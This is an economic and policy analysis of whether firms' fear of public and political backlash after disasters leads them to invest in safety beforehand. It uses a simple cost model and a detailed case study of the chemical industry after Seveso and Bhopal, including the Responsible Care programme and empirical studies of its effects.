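# Whether Fear of Backlash After a Disaster Makes Firms Invest in Safety

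## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Companies that run chemical plants, nuclear reactors or oil wells have reasons to spend money on safety because, after an accident, customers may leave, courts may award damages to the victims, and regulators may close the site. People who write about such industries often add fear of backlash. Backlash means the losses that public anger and political action impose on a firm or an industry after a disaster, beyond the damages it must pay to victims. It can include boycotts, hostile hearings, withdrawn permits, expensive new rules or the end of a whole line of business. The argument is that a firm that expects such losses will pay to prevent the disaster without any law forcing it to. Anticipated backlash, which a firm expects and can act on before any disaster of its own, would then do part of a regulator's work, and sooner.

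The argument is strongest where other pressures on firms fail. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, the American law and economics scholars Polinsky and Shavell (2010) held that firms would often improve their products even without the threat of lawsuits, because sales may fall if the products harm consumers. But people who live beside a chemical plant usually buy nothing from it and cannot punish it by shopping elsewhere. They can vote, march and petition, so backlash can punish harms that the market misses. It can also cost a firm far more than any court would award. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, described the airship after the Hindenburg fire as "a dead technology from that point on", in remarks reported by the news site Futurism, and sees a real risk of a similar moment for artificial intelligence. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and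 security policy, makes the same point about nuclear power. More than half of Americans wanted to expand it in the early 1970s, but most of that support was gone by the mid-1980s.

A firm with that much to lose, and with better knowledge of its own hazards than any inspector, ought to spend heavily on prevention before legislators notice the problem. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, came close to this position in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They wrote that unsafe products could bring "burdensome regulation of the industry", so a company that has a long enough horizon and deals repeatedly with customers and regulators should take the value of safety into account. But they argued that this incentive is probably too weak for AI companies.

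For the claim to hold, the people who set the safety budget must expect a disaster to bring backlash and must give that expectation some weight. The loss from backlash must be large compared with the cost of prevention, and prevention must be the cheapest way to avoid that loss. Most discussion concerns the size of the backlash. Less attention goes to whether prevention is the cheapest option, although a firm that is very afraid of public anger can still decide to spend money on lobbying instead of safety equipment.

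### What counts as "before"

Pre-incident safety spending means the money or staff a firm commits, or the delay it accepts, to prevent a disaster that has not yet happened. It includes what a firm spends after another firm's disaster to prevent the next one. For example, after the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, other chemical makers had seen the backlash but had not yet had a disaster themselves, so whatever they then spent on prevention counts.

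Spending on safety in an industry that has never had a disaster is the harder test of the claim, because executives must imagine the backlash or judge it from another industry's experience. Spending by competitors after a disaster shows only that firms can learn from an example, but this is easier to establish because researchers can measure spending from the date of the disaster. Later spending by the firm that had the disaster is weaker evidence still, because regulators and courts may order much of it whether or not the firm fears a backlash.

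### A model of the firm's choice

Economists treat safety as a trade between the cost of care and the loss that care might prevent. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, defined the efficient level of care as the one that minimises the cost of care plus the probability of an accident times the harm it does. A firm looking after its own interests solves almost the same problem. It picks safety spending s to minimise

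s + p(s) × D

where p(s) is the yearly chance of a disaster at that level of spending and D is the loss the firm itself would bear. The only difference from the efficient choice is that D may be much smaller than the harm. Backlash matters because it adds to D.

Take an invented firm, with all sums in millions of dollars, and let p(s) = 0.02 × exp(−s/10). If the firm spends nothing, it has a 2% chance of a disaster each year. Every 6.9 it spends halves that chance. One further million reduces the expected loss by 0.002 × D × exp(−s/10), and the firm stops spending when the saving has shrunk to one million. Solving for s gives

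s = 10 × ln(0.002 × D)

or zero where the formula turns negative. The table gives the result for four values of D, on the assumption that a disaster does 10,000 of harm to society as a whole.

| What the firm would lose | D | Safety spending | Yearly chance of disaster | Firm's total yearly cost | Expected yearly harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages only | 500 | 0 | 2% | 10 | 200 |
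| Damages and backlash | 2,000 | 13.9 | 0.5% | 23.9 | 50 |
| The full social harm | 10,000 | 30 | 0.1% | 40 | 10 |
| Damages and backlash, after 5 of lobbying | 1,000 | 6.9 | 1% | 21.9 | 100 |

With damages of 500 million, the first million of safety spending saves the firm exactly one million, so it has no reason to begin. Adding 1,500 million of backlash raises its spending from nothing to 13.9 million. That is less than half of the 30 million it would spend if it bore the full harm, but it removes 150 million of the 200 million in expected yearly harm. The remaining 16 million of spending would remove only another 40 million. This gives some support to the claim, since backlash can prevent most of the expected harm without being as large as the harm itself.

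This reassuring result depends on early spending reducing risk the most. Some hazards have only one effective remedy, and it is expensive. If that remedy cost 45 a year and removed the risk entirely, a firm facing a loss of 2,000 would refuse it because it would save the firm only 40 a year in expected losses, even though society would have gained 200.

### Lobbying in place of safety

Now suppose the firm can cut the backlash from 1,500 to 500 by spending 5 a year on lobbying. D falls to 1,000, safety spending falls from 13.9 to 6.9, and the firm's total cost, including lobbying, falls from 23.9 to 21.9. The firm therefore lobbies and saves about 2 a year, while the chance of a disaster doubles and expected harm rises by 50. It halves its safety spending even though, without lobbying, it expects the backlash to cost three times as much as the damages.

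Lobbying of this kind is a form of deflection, as are publicity and concealment. Deflection is spending that reduces the political or reputational damage from a disaster without making the disaster less likely. It competes with safety for the same money, and it is worth buying because the firm fears backlash. If the firm feared a backlash of only 300, and lobbying could still remove two-thirds of it, the lobbying would be worth 2.9, and the firm would not pay 5 for it. At 1,500, the firm would pay up to 6.9. Greater fear therefore makes both safety and deflection more attractive, and which one a firm chooses depends on their prices.

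Laboratory evidence supports the general idea that protection against the consequences of a disaster crowds out prevention. In *Firm's protection against disasters*, Attanasi, Concina, Kamaté and colleagues (2019) put 150 people in the roles of firms and insurers. Each firm knew the probability of a catastrophe and could pay to lower it, buy insurance against the loss, or do both. Safety investment and insurance were substitutes. Insurance is related to lobbying but not the same, and real plant managers don't know the odds as the participants did, but the choice between safety and insurance has the same structure as the choice between safety and lobbying.

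Politics complicates the question, because voluntary safety work can itself be a way of heading off a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models citizens who find it costly to organise and demand regulation, so firms can do enough voluntarily to make that effort not worthwhile. The paper tests the idea on American releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat, and finds that a greater threat led firms to release less. This is about the best evidence that anticipated political action changes what firms do, but it concerns routine pollution, which a firm can measure and publicise. A firm that has reduced the chance of an explosion from 1% to 0.5% cannot demonstrate the improvement in the same way.

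It also matters how much a firm has to do before the public relents. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. If modest programmes are enough, fear of regulation will lead firms to do only that much. But the experiments dealt with environmental policy in ordinary times, and the same programmes may not satisfy anyone a week after a disaster. Firms can also appeal directly to legislators instead. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that AI executives' planning for a catastrophe centres on educating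 members of Congress.

### Limited assets

A firm is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause, because no court can make it pay more than it has. In Shavell's illustration, a party with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly as it would one of $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100 million may decide to build a reactor that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely. Shavell proved that where the injurer must pay for every accident it causes, a party takes no care if its assets are below a certain level, and above that level care rises with assets.

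Backlash does not solve this problem. If the firm in the example were worth 500, counting the value of its future profits, the damages alone would wipe it out, and the 1,500 of backlash would add nothing to its loss. The firm would spend nothing on safety however angry it expected the public to be. Fear of backlash should therefore increase safety spending most at large, profitable firms that expect to be around for decades, and least at thinly financed start-ups and at subsidiaries set up to keep a risk away from the parent company.

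A liability cap (a legal limit on the damages a firm must pay after an accident) weakens the incentive to invest in safety less than one might think, at least if the backlash is real. American law set such a cap for offshore oil spills. In the example, a rich firm whose damages are capped at 100 still faces 1,600 in total and still spends 11.6 on safety.

Shavell also compared two legal rules. Under one of them, negligence, a party that took proper care owes nothing, so it has a strong reason to take that much care. Public anger has no such standard, so a careful operator that has bad luck may be treated the same as a careless one, which weakens the incentive to be careful.

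### Shared backlash and free riding

Voters and legislators do not always distinguish one operator from another, so part of the backlash from one firm's disaster can fall on every firm in the industry. This part is called shared backlash. Suppose there are five identical firms and the 1,500 in backlash is split equally among them, 300 each. Each firm would now lose 500 in damages and 300 in backlash from a disaster of its own, and it spends 4.7 on safety. It would also lose 300 whenever one of the other four had a disaster, but spending on its own plant does not change that.

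All five firms would do better if they agreed to spend 13.9 each, because every firm's yearly cost, including its exposure to the others, would fall from 29.7 to 23.9. But if one firm cut its spending back to 4.7 while the rest kept to the agreement, its yearly cost would be only 20.7. This is free riding, and self-regulation, in which an industry writes safety rules and applies them to its own members, has to overcome it. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a well-known attempt.

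Askell and colleagues describe AI safety as a collective action problem. They add that delay hurts a firm when being first to market is profitable. One of the conditions they list as making cooperation more likely is a large shared loss if everybody cuts corners. Shared backlash therefore weakens each firm's individual incentive to invest in safety, but it also gives firms a joint reason to police one another. Which effect is stronger depends on whether firms can detect and punish those that cheat.

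Competition can even strengthen the incentive to invest in safety when accidents are small. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one supplier of a language model and several competing businesses that build on it and bear the reputational losses and regulatory penalties when it misbehaves. Competition generally led the businesses to invest more in safety than would have maximised their joint profit, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the rest. The supplier might invest too little, because it does not collect all the gains that its safety work creates for others. Tsoy's model covers frequent, minor errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. When a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice, the customer goes to another agency, which gains a sale. The omission matters for backlash because customers may turn against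 the technology altogether after a catastrophe, in which case no rival would gain from it.

### Doubt about whether a disaster changes policy

The claim assumes that disasters lead to political action. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls a sudden, harmful event with a symbolic link to a policy problem a focusing event, and such events are usually expected to speed up legislation. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing attention, defocusing policy*, a working paper from the London School of Economics, argued that the attention often doesn't lead to policy. In their account, a disaster makes voters more worried, but it also destroys output and adds rebuilding costs, which leaves the government with less money and time for prevention. When the second effect is larger, policy weakens even though voters are more worried.

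They reviewed earlier research that fits this picture. Across 85 countries, the frequency and severity of natural hazards were generally not associated with better policy for reducing disaster risk. Mainstream European parties did not talk more about the environment after severe weather. Purely as an illustration, they also looked at the storms of 1990, when Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had far more climate-related disasters than usual. They compared the change in climate laws there with the change in twelve other Western European countries, a method called difference-in-differences. The four storm-struck countries passed fewer laws to limit climate change over the following decade. The sample is small, at sixteen countries. Neither group had passed any such law before 1990, so the usual check on this method, whether the groups followed similar paths beforehand, is not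 very informative.

A better reason for caution in applying this to companies is that legislators have someone to blame after an industrial disaster, unlike after a storm. They can make the industry pay for the new rules, and the accident seldom does enough damage to strain a national budget. Industrial disasters therefore probably lead to new laws more often than storms do.

Ordinary harm produces little backlash. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) classified the responses to roughly 1,060 recorded AI incidents and found changes in law or policy after 79 of them, or 7.45%. That figure includes companies' own policies, such as TikTok's addition of a Dutch version of its privacy policy. Changes to the AI system's design, meant to stop the problem from recurring, followed 112 incidents, and AI companies initiated nearly all of those changes. Most recorded incidents fall far short of a disaster,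 so the 7% is a poor guide to what would follow a catastrophe. But it gives a fair idea of what executives have seen so far, which probably shapes what they expect. If the firm in the example put the chance of backlash at one half, it would spend 9.2 on safety instead of 13.9.

### Short horizons

Backlash lowers profits over years of stricter rules, and the people who set the safety budget may be gone before most of the losses occur. An executive who expects to sell the company or leave after only a third of the 1,500 has been lost will count only 500, and so will spend the same 6.9 on safety as the firm that lobbies. *The effect of AV company business models on safety* (2022), a blog post on self-driving vehicles (AVs), makes this point about start-ups. The case for light regulation often relies on companies following their long-term interest, but a developer that plans an early exit may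 have no long-term interest to protect.

Individuals may have even less at stake than their firms. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argued that the personal downside of taking an extinction risk can be small compared with the personal gain, even for someone who cares a good deal about the future. Fear of backlash also gives no reason to prevent extinction itself, because no one would be left to be angry.

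The effects of these weaknesses multiply. If backlash has only a 50% chance of happening and the firm bears a fifth of it, the original 1,500 counts for 150, and safety spending drops to 2.6. None of the assumptions behind that figure is extreme.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Testing the claim against real industries means estimating how much firms spent, on what, and why, all of which are hard to observe. Companies rarely publish safety budgets, and the figures that exist tend to combine safety with maintenance, training and ordinary replacement of equipment. A new valve may be bought as much for output as for safety. Researchers instead use substitutes such as the number of safety staff, inspection results, rates of minor accidents or the length of a delay. Minor accidents are a doubtful substitute because the measures that prevent slips and burns may do nothing to prevent the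 rare event that destroys a plant.

Disasters are too rare to supply the missing evidence. In the example, the firm that spends nothing on safety has an 82% chance of going ten years without a disaster, and the firm that spends 13.9 has a 95% chance, so a decade without a disaster does little to tell them apart. Even in an industry of twenty such firms, the expected number of disasters over ten years is four if they all spend nothing and one if they all spend 13.9, and chance could easily hide that difference. Executives have the same difficulty, because a firm can cut its safety budget for years and take the absence of disaster as proof that the money was wasted.

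A disaster frightens the industry and prompts legislation at about the same time, so a rise in safety spending over the next few years could come from fear, new rules or the expectation of new rules. Difference-in-differences helps when a law covers only some of the firms that watched the same disaster. Spending that began before anyone had drafted a rule, or that went well beyond what the rule required, is better evidence of fear than spending that began on the compliance date. An event study, which estimates what an event cost a firm from the abnormal movement of its share price, can show that investors expected competitors to suffer as well. This helps in judging how large D is and how much of it firms share, but it doesn't show what the firms did next. A fall in competitors' shares may also partly reflect the expected cost of the new safety measures.

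Motive is the hardest part to establish. Firms like to describe what they do as voluntary and responsible. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, found the sudden enthusiasm of American companies for voluntary environmental protection "strange, if not downright suspicious", and went through the rival explanations, including the possibility that cutting pollution also cut costs. A safety measure that pays for itself does not show that the firm feared backlash. Conscience is another rival explanation. Askell and colleagues point out that the people who run and staff companies care about the effects of their products, and that this mostly pushes towards safety. Firms also have an interest in saying that fear of public anger keeps them careful, because this is an argument against regulating them. Statements to legislators and journalists therefore deserve less weight than internal memoranda, board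 minutes, testimony under oath, and records of money spent when nobody outside the company was asking for it.

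## Chemical makers before and after Bhopal

In July 1976, eight years before Bhopal, a reactor overheated at a plant near Seveso, north of Milan, and a cloud containing dioxin drifted over the neighbouring towns. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the Swiss drug maker Hoffmann-La Roche. No one died in the first days, but thousands of animals did, children developed a disfiguring skin disease, and more than 700 people had to leave their homes. The European Community responded in 1982 with the Seveso Directive, which made companies handling dangerous substances identify their major hazards, plan for accidents and report to the authorities. Because the law also applied to firms that had nothing to do with the accident, any chemical executive could see by then that a disaster at one company might bring new rules for everybody.

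### Why Canadian producers wrote a code before Bhopal

Canadian producers had begun to act on that lesson before the directive passed. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, describe Seveso as the first of a series of widely reported accidents that turned the public against the industry and led to calls for stricter regulation. In the early 1980s Dow Canada measured how people's opinion of it varied with their distance from its plants. People living within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, while those further away judged it by what they thought of the chemical industry. Dow could therefore run its own plants safely and still be unpopular with most of the country, which gave it a reason to care how other firms ran theirs.

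The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association adopted a one-page, non-binding Statement of Policy on Responsible Care in 1979. About a dozen members signed it in 1983, after the public had learned more about Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where chemical waste had contaminated homes and a school. Several other members refused, partly because their lawyers feared that, after an accident, a judge would treat the promise as the standard of care the firm should have met. So the threat of damages, which should encourage safety, also discouraged some firms from publicly committing to it.

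According to Moffet and colleagues, the association hoped that voluntary action would forestall restrictive regulation. The federal government had begun to review its law on environmental contaminants, and the producers had watched rules multiply in the United States. The association's president, Jean Bélanger, said that a distrusted industry could face "harsh and perhaps unmanageable restrictions". He was speaking in 1990, with hindsight, but the account is probably true, because an industry gains little by admitting that it wrote a safety code to avoid regulation.

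Signing became a condition of membership in 1984, after a poll showed wide distrust of the industry and after Bhopal. The association also asked its members to carry out safety audits. The demanding parts of the programme came later: six codes with 152 elements, a panel of outside experts and environmental and labour advocates who criticised the drafts, and external verification from 1994. Before Bhopal, five years of anticipated backlash had produced only a one-page statement of intentions and about a dozen signatures. This supports the claim that firms respond to fear of regulation, but the response required very little of them.

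### What Union Carbide knew

Union Carbide, an American company, owned just over half of the Indian subsidiary that ran a pesticide plant at Bhopal, in central India. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development (2014) reports that the plant stood less than two kilometres from the railway station, with shanty towns against its boundary. At its busiest it employed nearly 1,000 people, most of them unskilled. The plant stored methyl isocyanate, a volatile and very poisonous liquid that reacts violently with water. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank, the contents overheated, and gas spread over the city as people slept, killing thousands.

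Almost none of the plant's equipment for this kind of emergency was working. *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, a page on a campaigners' website, quotes the company's admissions in its 1985 report. The scrubber, which washes escaping gas with caustic soda, had been on standby since 23 October, when the methyl isocyanate unit shut down with 183,000 pounds (about 83 tonnes) of the chemical in store. The flare tower, which burns off gas, was out of service for maintenance. The liquid in the tank was at 15 to 20°C, although the rules required about 0°C. Colder liquid would have reacted more slowly and given the staff more time.

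The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) lists a fourth safeguard that was unavailable, a water curtain. It reports that the caustic soda in the scrubber was warm the next morning, so the scrubber may have neutralised some of the gas even though it was offline. It also quotes a judgement that Bhopal's equipment and procedures were "well below the safety standards found at its sister plant" in Institute, West Virginia. The local government knew about some of the safety problems too.

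Union Carbide, the plant's American parent, knew about the hazard. Its inspectors visited Bhopal in 1982 and reported that equipment failure or operating mistakes could release toxic material, although the company later maintained that the plant had dealt with their findings. *Rethinking Bhopal*, an engineering analysis, describes a more specific warning. On 11 September 1984, twelve weeks before the disaster, Union Carbide's management received a safety survey of the methyl isocyanate unit in West Virginia, whose blueprints the designers of the Bhopal plant had used. The survey described how cooling water leaking from a condenser could start a runaway reaction in a storage tank. At Bhopal, water also started a runaway reaction in a storage tank, but it got in by a different route, which is still disputed.

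This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a firm with a lot to lose will spend on prevention. The safeguards already existed, and keeping them running would have cost little compared with what the company lost. Union Carbide was also rich enough to be deterred, since it paid a $470 million settlement in 1989 and stayed in business. But the plant was losing money and the company had been trying to sell it, so its managers had little reason to think about the plant's long-term future. They had also never seen a leak kill a city's residents, so they probably put the chance close to zero and had little fear of a backlash.

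After the disaster, Union Carbide spent about $5 million on extra safety equipment at its West Virginia unit for methyl isocyanate, the chemical that had leaked at Bhopal, before restarting the unit in 1985. That August, a different chemical leaked from the same site and more than 130 people went to hospital.

### The American programme and the laws that arrived with it

In the United States, the industry responded through the Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council. The association launched an outreach and emergency planning programme in 1985, and its members ratified an American version of Responsible Care in October 1989. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, collects the executives' explanations. Robert Kennedy, who ran Union Carbide at the time, said that Bhopal, more than anything else, had put the industry on the path to Responsible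 Care. Dave Buzzelli, a Dow Chemical vice president who had been president of Dow Canada when it polled its neighbours, said that a spotless record would not protect a company, because "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". Bhopal was already affecting other companies' insurance in 1985, when one broker complained that underwriters treated any operation involving chemicals, however harmless, as if it were another Bhopal.

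King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. The association said the programme was meant to improve its members' environmental and safety performance, and thereby the public's opinion of them.

Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which covered community relations and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and customers' handling of products. The codes contained more than 100 management practices, which specified procedures rather than results. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could in principle comply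 by using less paper in its offices.

Enforcement was weak. Each firm assessed itself once a year and sent in a form signed by its chief executive. No outsider checked the answers, whereas the nuclear industry's own institute could pass its assessments to the government regulator. By the time King and Lenox wrote, the American association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes, and one of its board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because American antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors may impose on one another. Members gave thousands of visitors tours of their plants, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising to humanise the industry. No comparable total exists for what members spent on preventing leaks and explosions, so researchers have had to study outcomes instead.

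The results are hard to interpret because Congress was also passing new laws on chemical hazards. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 required local emergency plans and made plants report their releases of toxic chemicals, which the government published as the Toxics Release Inventory. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require much tighter controls on hazardous air pollutants and new rules on chemical accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its process safety rule in 1992, and the Environmental Protection Agency followed in 1996 with a rule that made plants plan for their worst possible release.

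So self-regulation did not spare the industry from government regulation, though it may have softened some of the rules. Because of these laws, a fall in emissions or accidents after 1989 is weak evidence that the programme worked. Comparing members with non-members removes any effect the laws had on both groups equally, but not the effect of rules that put a heavier burden on the large plants and dangerous chemicals in which members specialised.

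### Members' emissions fell no faster

King and Lenox published the first large test of Responsible Care in 2000. They used Toxics Release Inventory data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated each plant's expected releases from its size and industry branch. Plants that released more than expected counted as poor performers. The program had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the plants.

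Membership patterns fit a fear of shared backlash. Larger firms were more likely to belong, as were firms that concentrated on chemicals and firms whose names or brands the researchers' business students recognised. These firms had the most to lose from a bad reputation shared across the industry. But members were also dirtier than other firms in the same branch, as one would expect if some joined to shield themselves from criticism.

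Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and improvement sped up after 1989, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though that test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They concluded, reasonably, that the programme had probably not sped up its members' improvement, and were cautious about saying that it had slowed improvement down. They also suggested that members might simply have reported their emissions more carefully.

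Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that firms choose whether to join. A firm joins as a whole, so conditions at its other plants can bring a plant into the programme without affecting that plant's own pollution. For example, if local pressure in New Jersey persuades Dow to join, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. The published study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar non-member plants, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. An earlier version, with fewer plants, found a smaller increase, and only in some of its calculations. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that members on average cut pollution more than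 non-members.

### Members may have had fewer accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they combined pollution data with OSHA's accident records for 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. They found 304 accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital. Member plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year for every 100 plants, against 1.12 at other plants. That comparison is biased against the programme, because large firms with hazardous processes were more likely to join it.

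To correct for this, the economists needed an instrument, which is something that makes a firm more likely to join the programme but does not otherwise affect its accidents. If firms with this characteristic have fewer accidents, the programme is the only available explanation. The economists chose the share of hazardous air pollutants in a firm's total toxic releases. The law already required firms to control these pollutants, so a firm with a high share would lose little by also making the programme's pledge to cut pollution, and would gain good publicity. In their data, firms with a higher share were more likely to be members.

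The table gives their estimates for member plants, as accidents a year for every 100 plants.

| Type of accident | Without the programme | With the programme | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 |
| Process accidents, or accidents involving breaches of rules related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

If the main estimate, a reduction of 2.99 or 69.3%, is right, members avoided well over 200 serious accidents in 14 years, and Responsible Care is one of the most successful voluntary safety programmes anywhere. But the estimates in the "Without the programme" column are odd. They imply that without the programme member plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-member plants actually had. The second row also covers a subset of the accidents in the first, so its true rate can't be higher,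 yet the estimate is 6.70 against 4.31. This can happen because the economists estimated each row separately, but it shows how imprecise the figures are. The reductions in the first two rows are significant only at the 10% level, and the reduction in fatal accidents is not significant at all.

The published study also reports a simpler method, which matches member plants with non-member plants that are similar in the recorded data. This method gives an estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 30%. It cannot account for differences missing from the data, but the estimate is more believable for a programme without inspectors or penalties.

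### Testing the instrument

The larger estimate depends on the assumption that the share of hazardous air pollutants affects accidents only through membership. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran give three reasons to accept it. Equipment that burns or absorbs waste gas before it leaves the chimney does not stop a worker from falling or a reactor from overheating. Different agencies regulate air pollution and workplace safety, and they coordinate poorly. Even if plants cut their emissions of cancer-causing chemicals, the illnesses take years to appear and would not be counted as accidents.

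These arguments deal with pollution controls, but the chemicals themselves are a bigger problem. The legal list of hazardous air pollutants includes phosgene and methyl isocyanate. A firm whose releases consist largely of such substances probably handles more of them, which could make serious accidents more likely whether or not it joins the programme. The method would then understate the programme's benefit. It could just as easily overstate it. The 1990 amendments that tightened the controls on these pollutants also led to the accident rules of 1992 and 1996, and firms with a lot of hazardous chemicals had to comply with both. Their accidents might have fallen because of the law rather than the programme.

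The timing is also awkward because the sample starts in 1988, two years before Congress ordered the new controls on hazardous air pollutants. In those first years, a firm could only have been anticipating them.

The instrument also seems to work differently in other years. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017), in *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, ran a very similar model on data from 1995 to 2010. For 1995 to 2004, they found that firms with a higher share of hazardous air pollutants were less likely to be members, the reverse of the original result. They also found that membership did not significantly reduce accidents in those years. For 2005 to 2010, they found that membership reduced accidents, significant at the 10% level, but the instrument had no detectable link with membership in that period and so could not isolate the effect of membership.

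The same three economists had expected the reversal in an earlier draft. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) argued that firms already paying for compulsory controls would be unwilling to take on the cost of a voluntary programme too. That is as plausible as the original argument that such firms have little extra to pay. A variable that could be expected to push firms either way is a poor basis for an estimate.

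The original result may still be right for its own period, since the data only partly overlap and Li and colleagues left out plants that moved between member and non-member owners. Their draft suggests that the programme may have reduced accidents among early members in the first years, when the memory of Bhopal was fresh, and that other firms then caught up. The fairest reading is probably that the programme improved safety modestly at first.

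### Why safety and pollution might go different ways

A programme can reduce accidents without reducing pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by the costs and benefits of each improvement to the firm. An explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and raises its insurance and liability costs, whereas several of the pollutants in the inventory were unregulated, so a firm gained little by releasing less of them. Safety can also improve when senior managers pay more attention to it, since workers have their own reasons to cooperate, but cutting pollution usually means redesigning a process or buying treatment equipment. Signing an annual form and answering awkward questions from other chief executives at a meeting could therefore improve safety at little cost but not be enough to justify a new treatment plant.

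This explanation also weakens the case that fear of backlash was the motive. If accidents fell because preventing them saved money, the programme mainly reminded managers of what was already in their interest. Cutting pollution was a harder test because firms had to bear a cost for the sake of public opinion, and on pollution members did no better than other firms.

The accident records are also a poor guide to catastrophes. They count workers killed or taken to hospital, including by falls and machinery, and 14 years of records contain no accident like Bhopal.

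### Reputations and plants

The most direct evidence on backlash comes from share prices. Barnett and King (2008) searched newspapers for accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They excluded Bhopal, accidents without casualties and those that coincided with other important company news, leaving 92. For each, they ran an event study on the shares of other firms with chemical operations, 735 in all, over the five days after the accident.

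The backlash that investors expected other firms to share after an accident rose sharply after Bhopal and later disappeared. Before Bhopal, an accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3% on average. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the average loss was about 1.1%, and after 1989 it was negligible. The firm that had the accident lost only about 1% on average, so for a few years investors treated an accident at a competitor's plant almost as seriously as one at the firm's own.

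The early figure is uncertain, because only 4% of the observations, equivalent to three or four accidents, come from before Bhopal. The fall after 1989 rests on much more data. It could reflect the laws instead of the programme, because after Congress passed the 1990 amendments, another accident revealed less about future regulation. But the laws should have reduced the harm to other firms after any accident, and Barnett and King found the improvement specifically after accidents at member firms. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the association hurt other firms more than an accident at a non-member did, and afterwards the difference disappeared. Memories of Bhopal may also have faded, but when Barnett and King added the time since the disaster to their calculations, it explained nothing further.

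Barnett and King think the programme worked through communication. Companies had opened their plants to visitors, explained the risks and prepared a coordinated response, so an accident no longer came as frightening news about an unknown industry. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears. Barnett and King did not measure communication, so this is an interpretation. It would, however, explain how the industry could gain from the programme even though members' emissions fell no faster than anyone else's.

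Government inspectors seem to have been reassured as well. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned OSHA inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Planned inspections are informative because they aren't triggered by recent events at the plant. Members were no less likely to be inspected overall, so the relief was limited. Inspectors could reasonably spend less time on safer plants, but the evidence that members were safer is weak, and membership was easy to keep.

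Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite work by Givel, who reached a similar conclusion from the association's previously confidential papers, arguing that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. King's own studies led him to a similar view. In the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, he calls the programme a success "from a financial perspective" and worries that such schemes may gain "undue credence" with regulators and the public. The national commission that investigated the 2010 BP oil spill recommended a similar arrangement for offshore drilling.

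On this evidence the programme did more for the industry's reputation than for its plants, so a good part of it was deflection. The outreach was the part of the safety work that neighbours could see, but it also had some real value, because emergency planning can make a leak much less deadly even though it doesn't prevent one. No one had told the people living beside the Bhopal plant what to do in a leak, and a wet cloth over the face would have protected some of them.

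### Outside audits

Critics had long criticised the lack of outside checks. In 1992 campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group called 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Li and colleagues report that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced visits by reviewers from other member companies, but the reviewers did not carry out audits or look for breaches of the law. When the campaigners repeated their survey in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to provide the information.

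In 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by independent auditors, which members had to obtain between 2005 and 2007. Li and colleagues wrote in 2014 that a firm could certify to the association's own management standard or to a version combined with ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard, and had to renew its certificate every three years.

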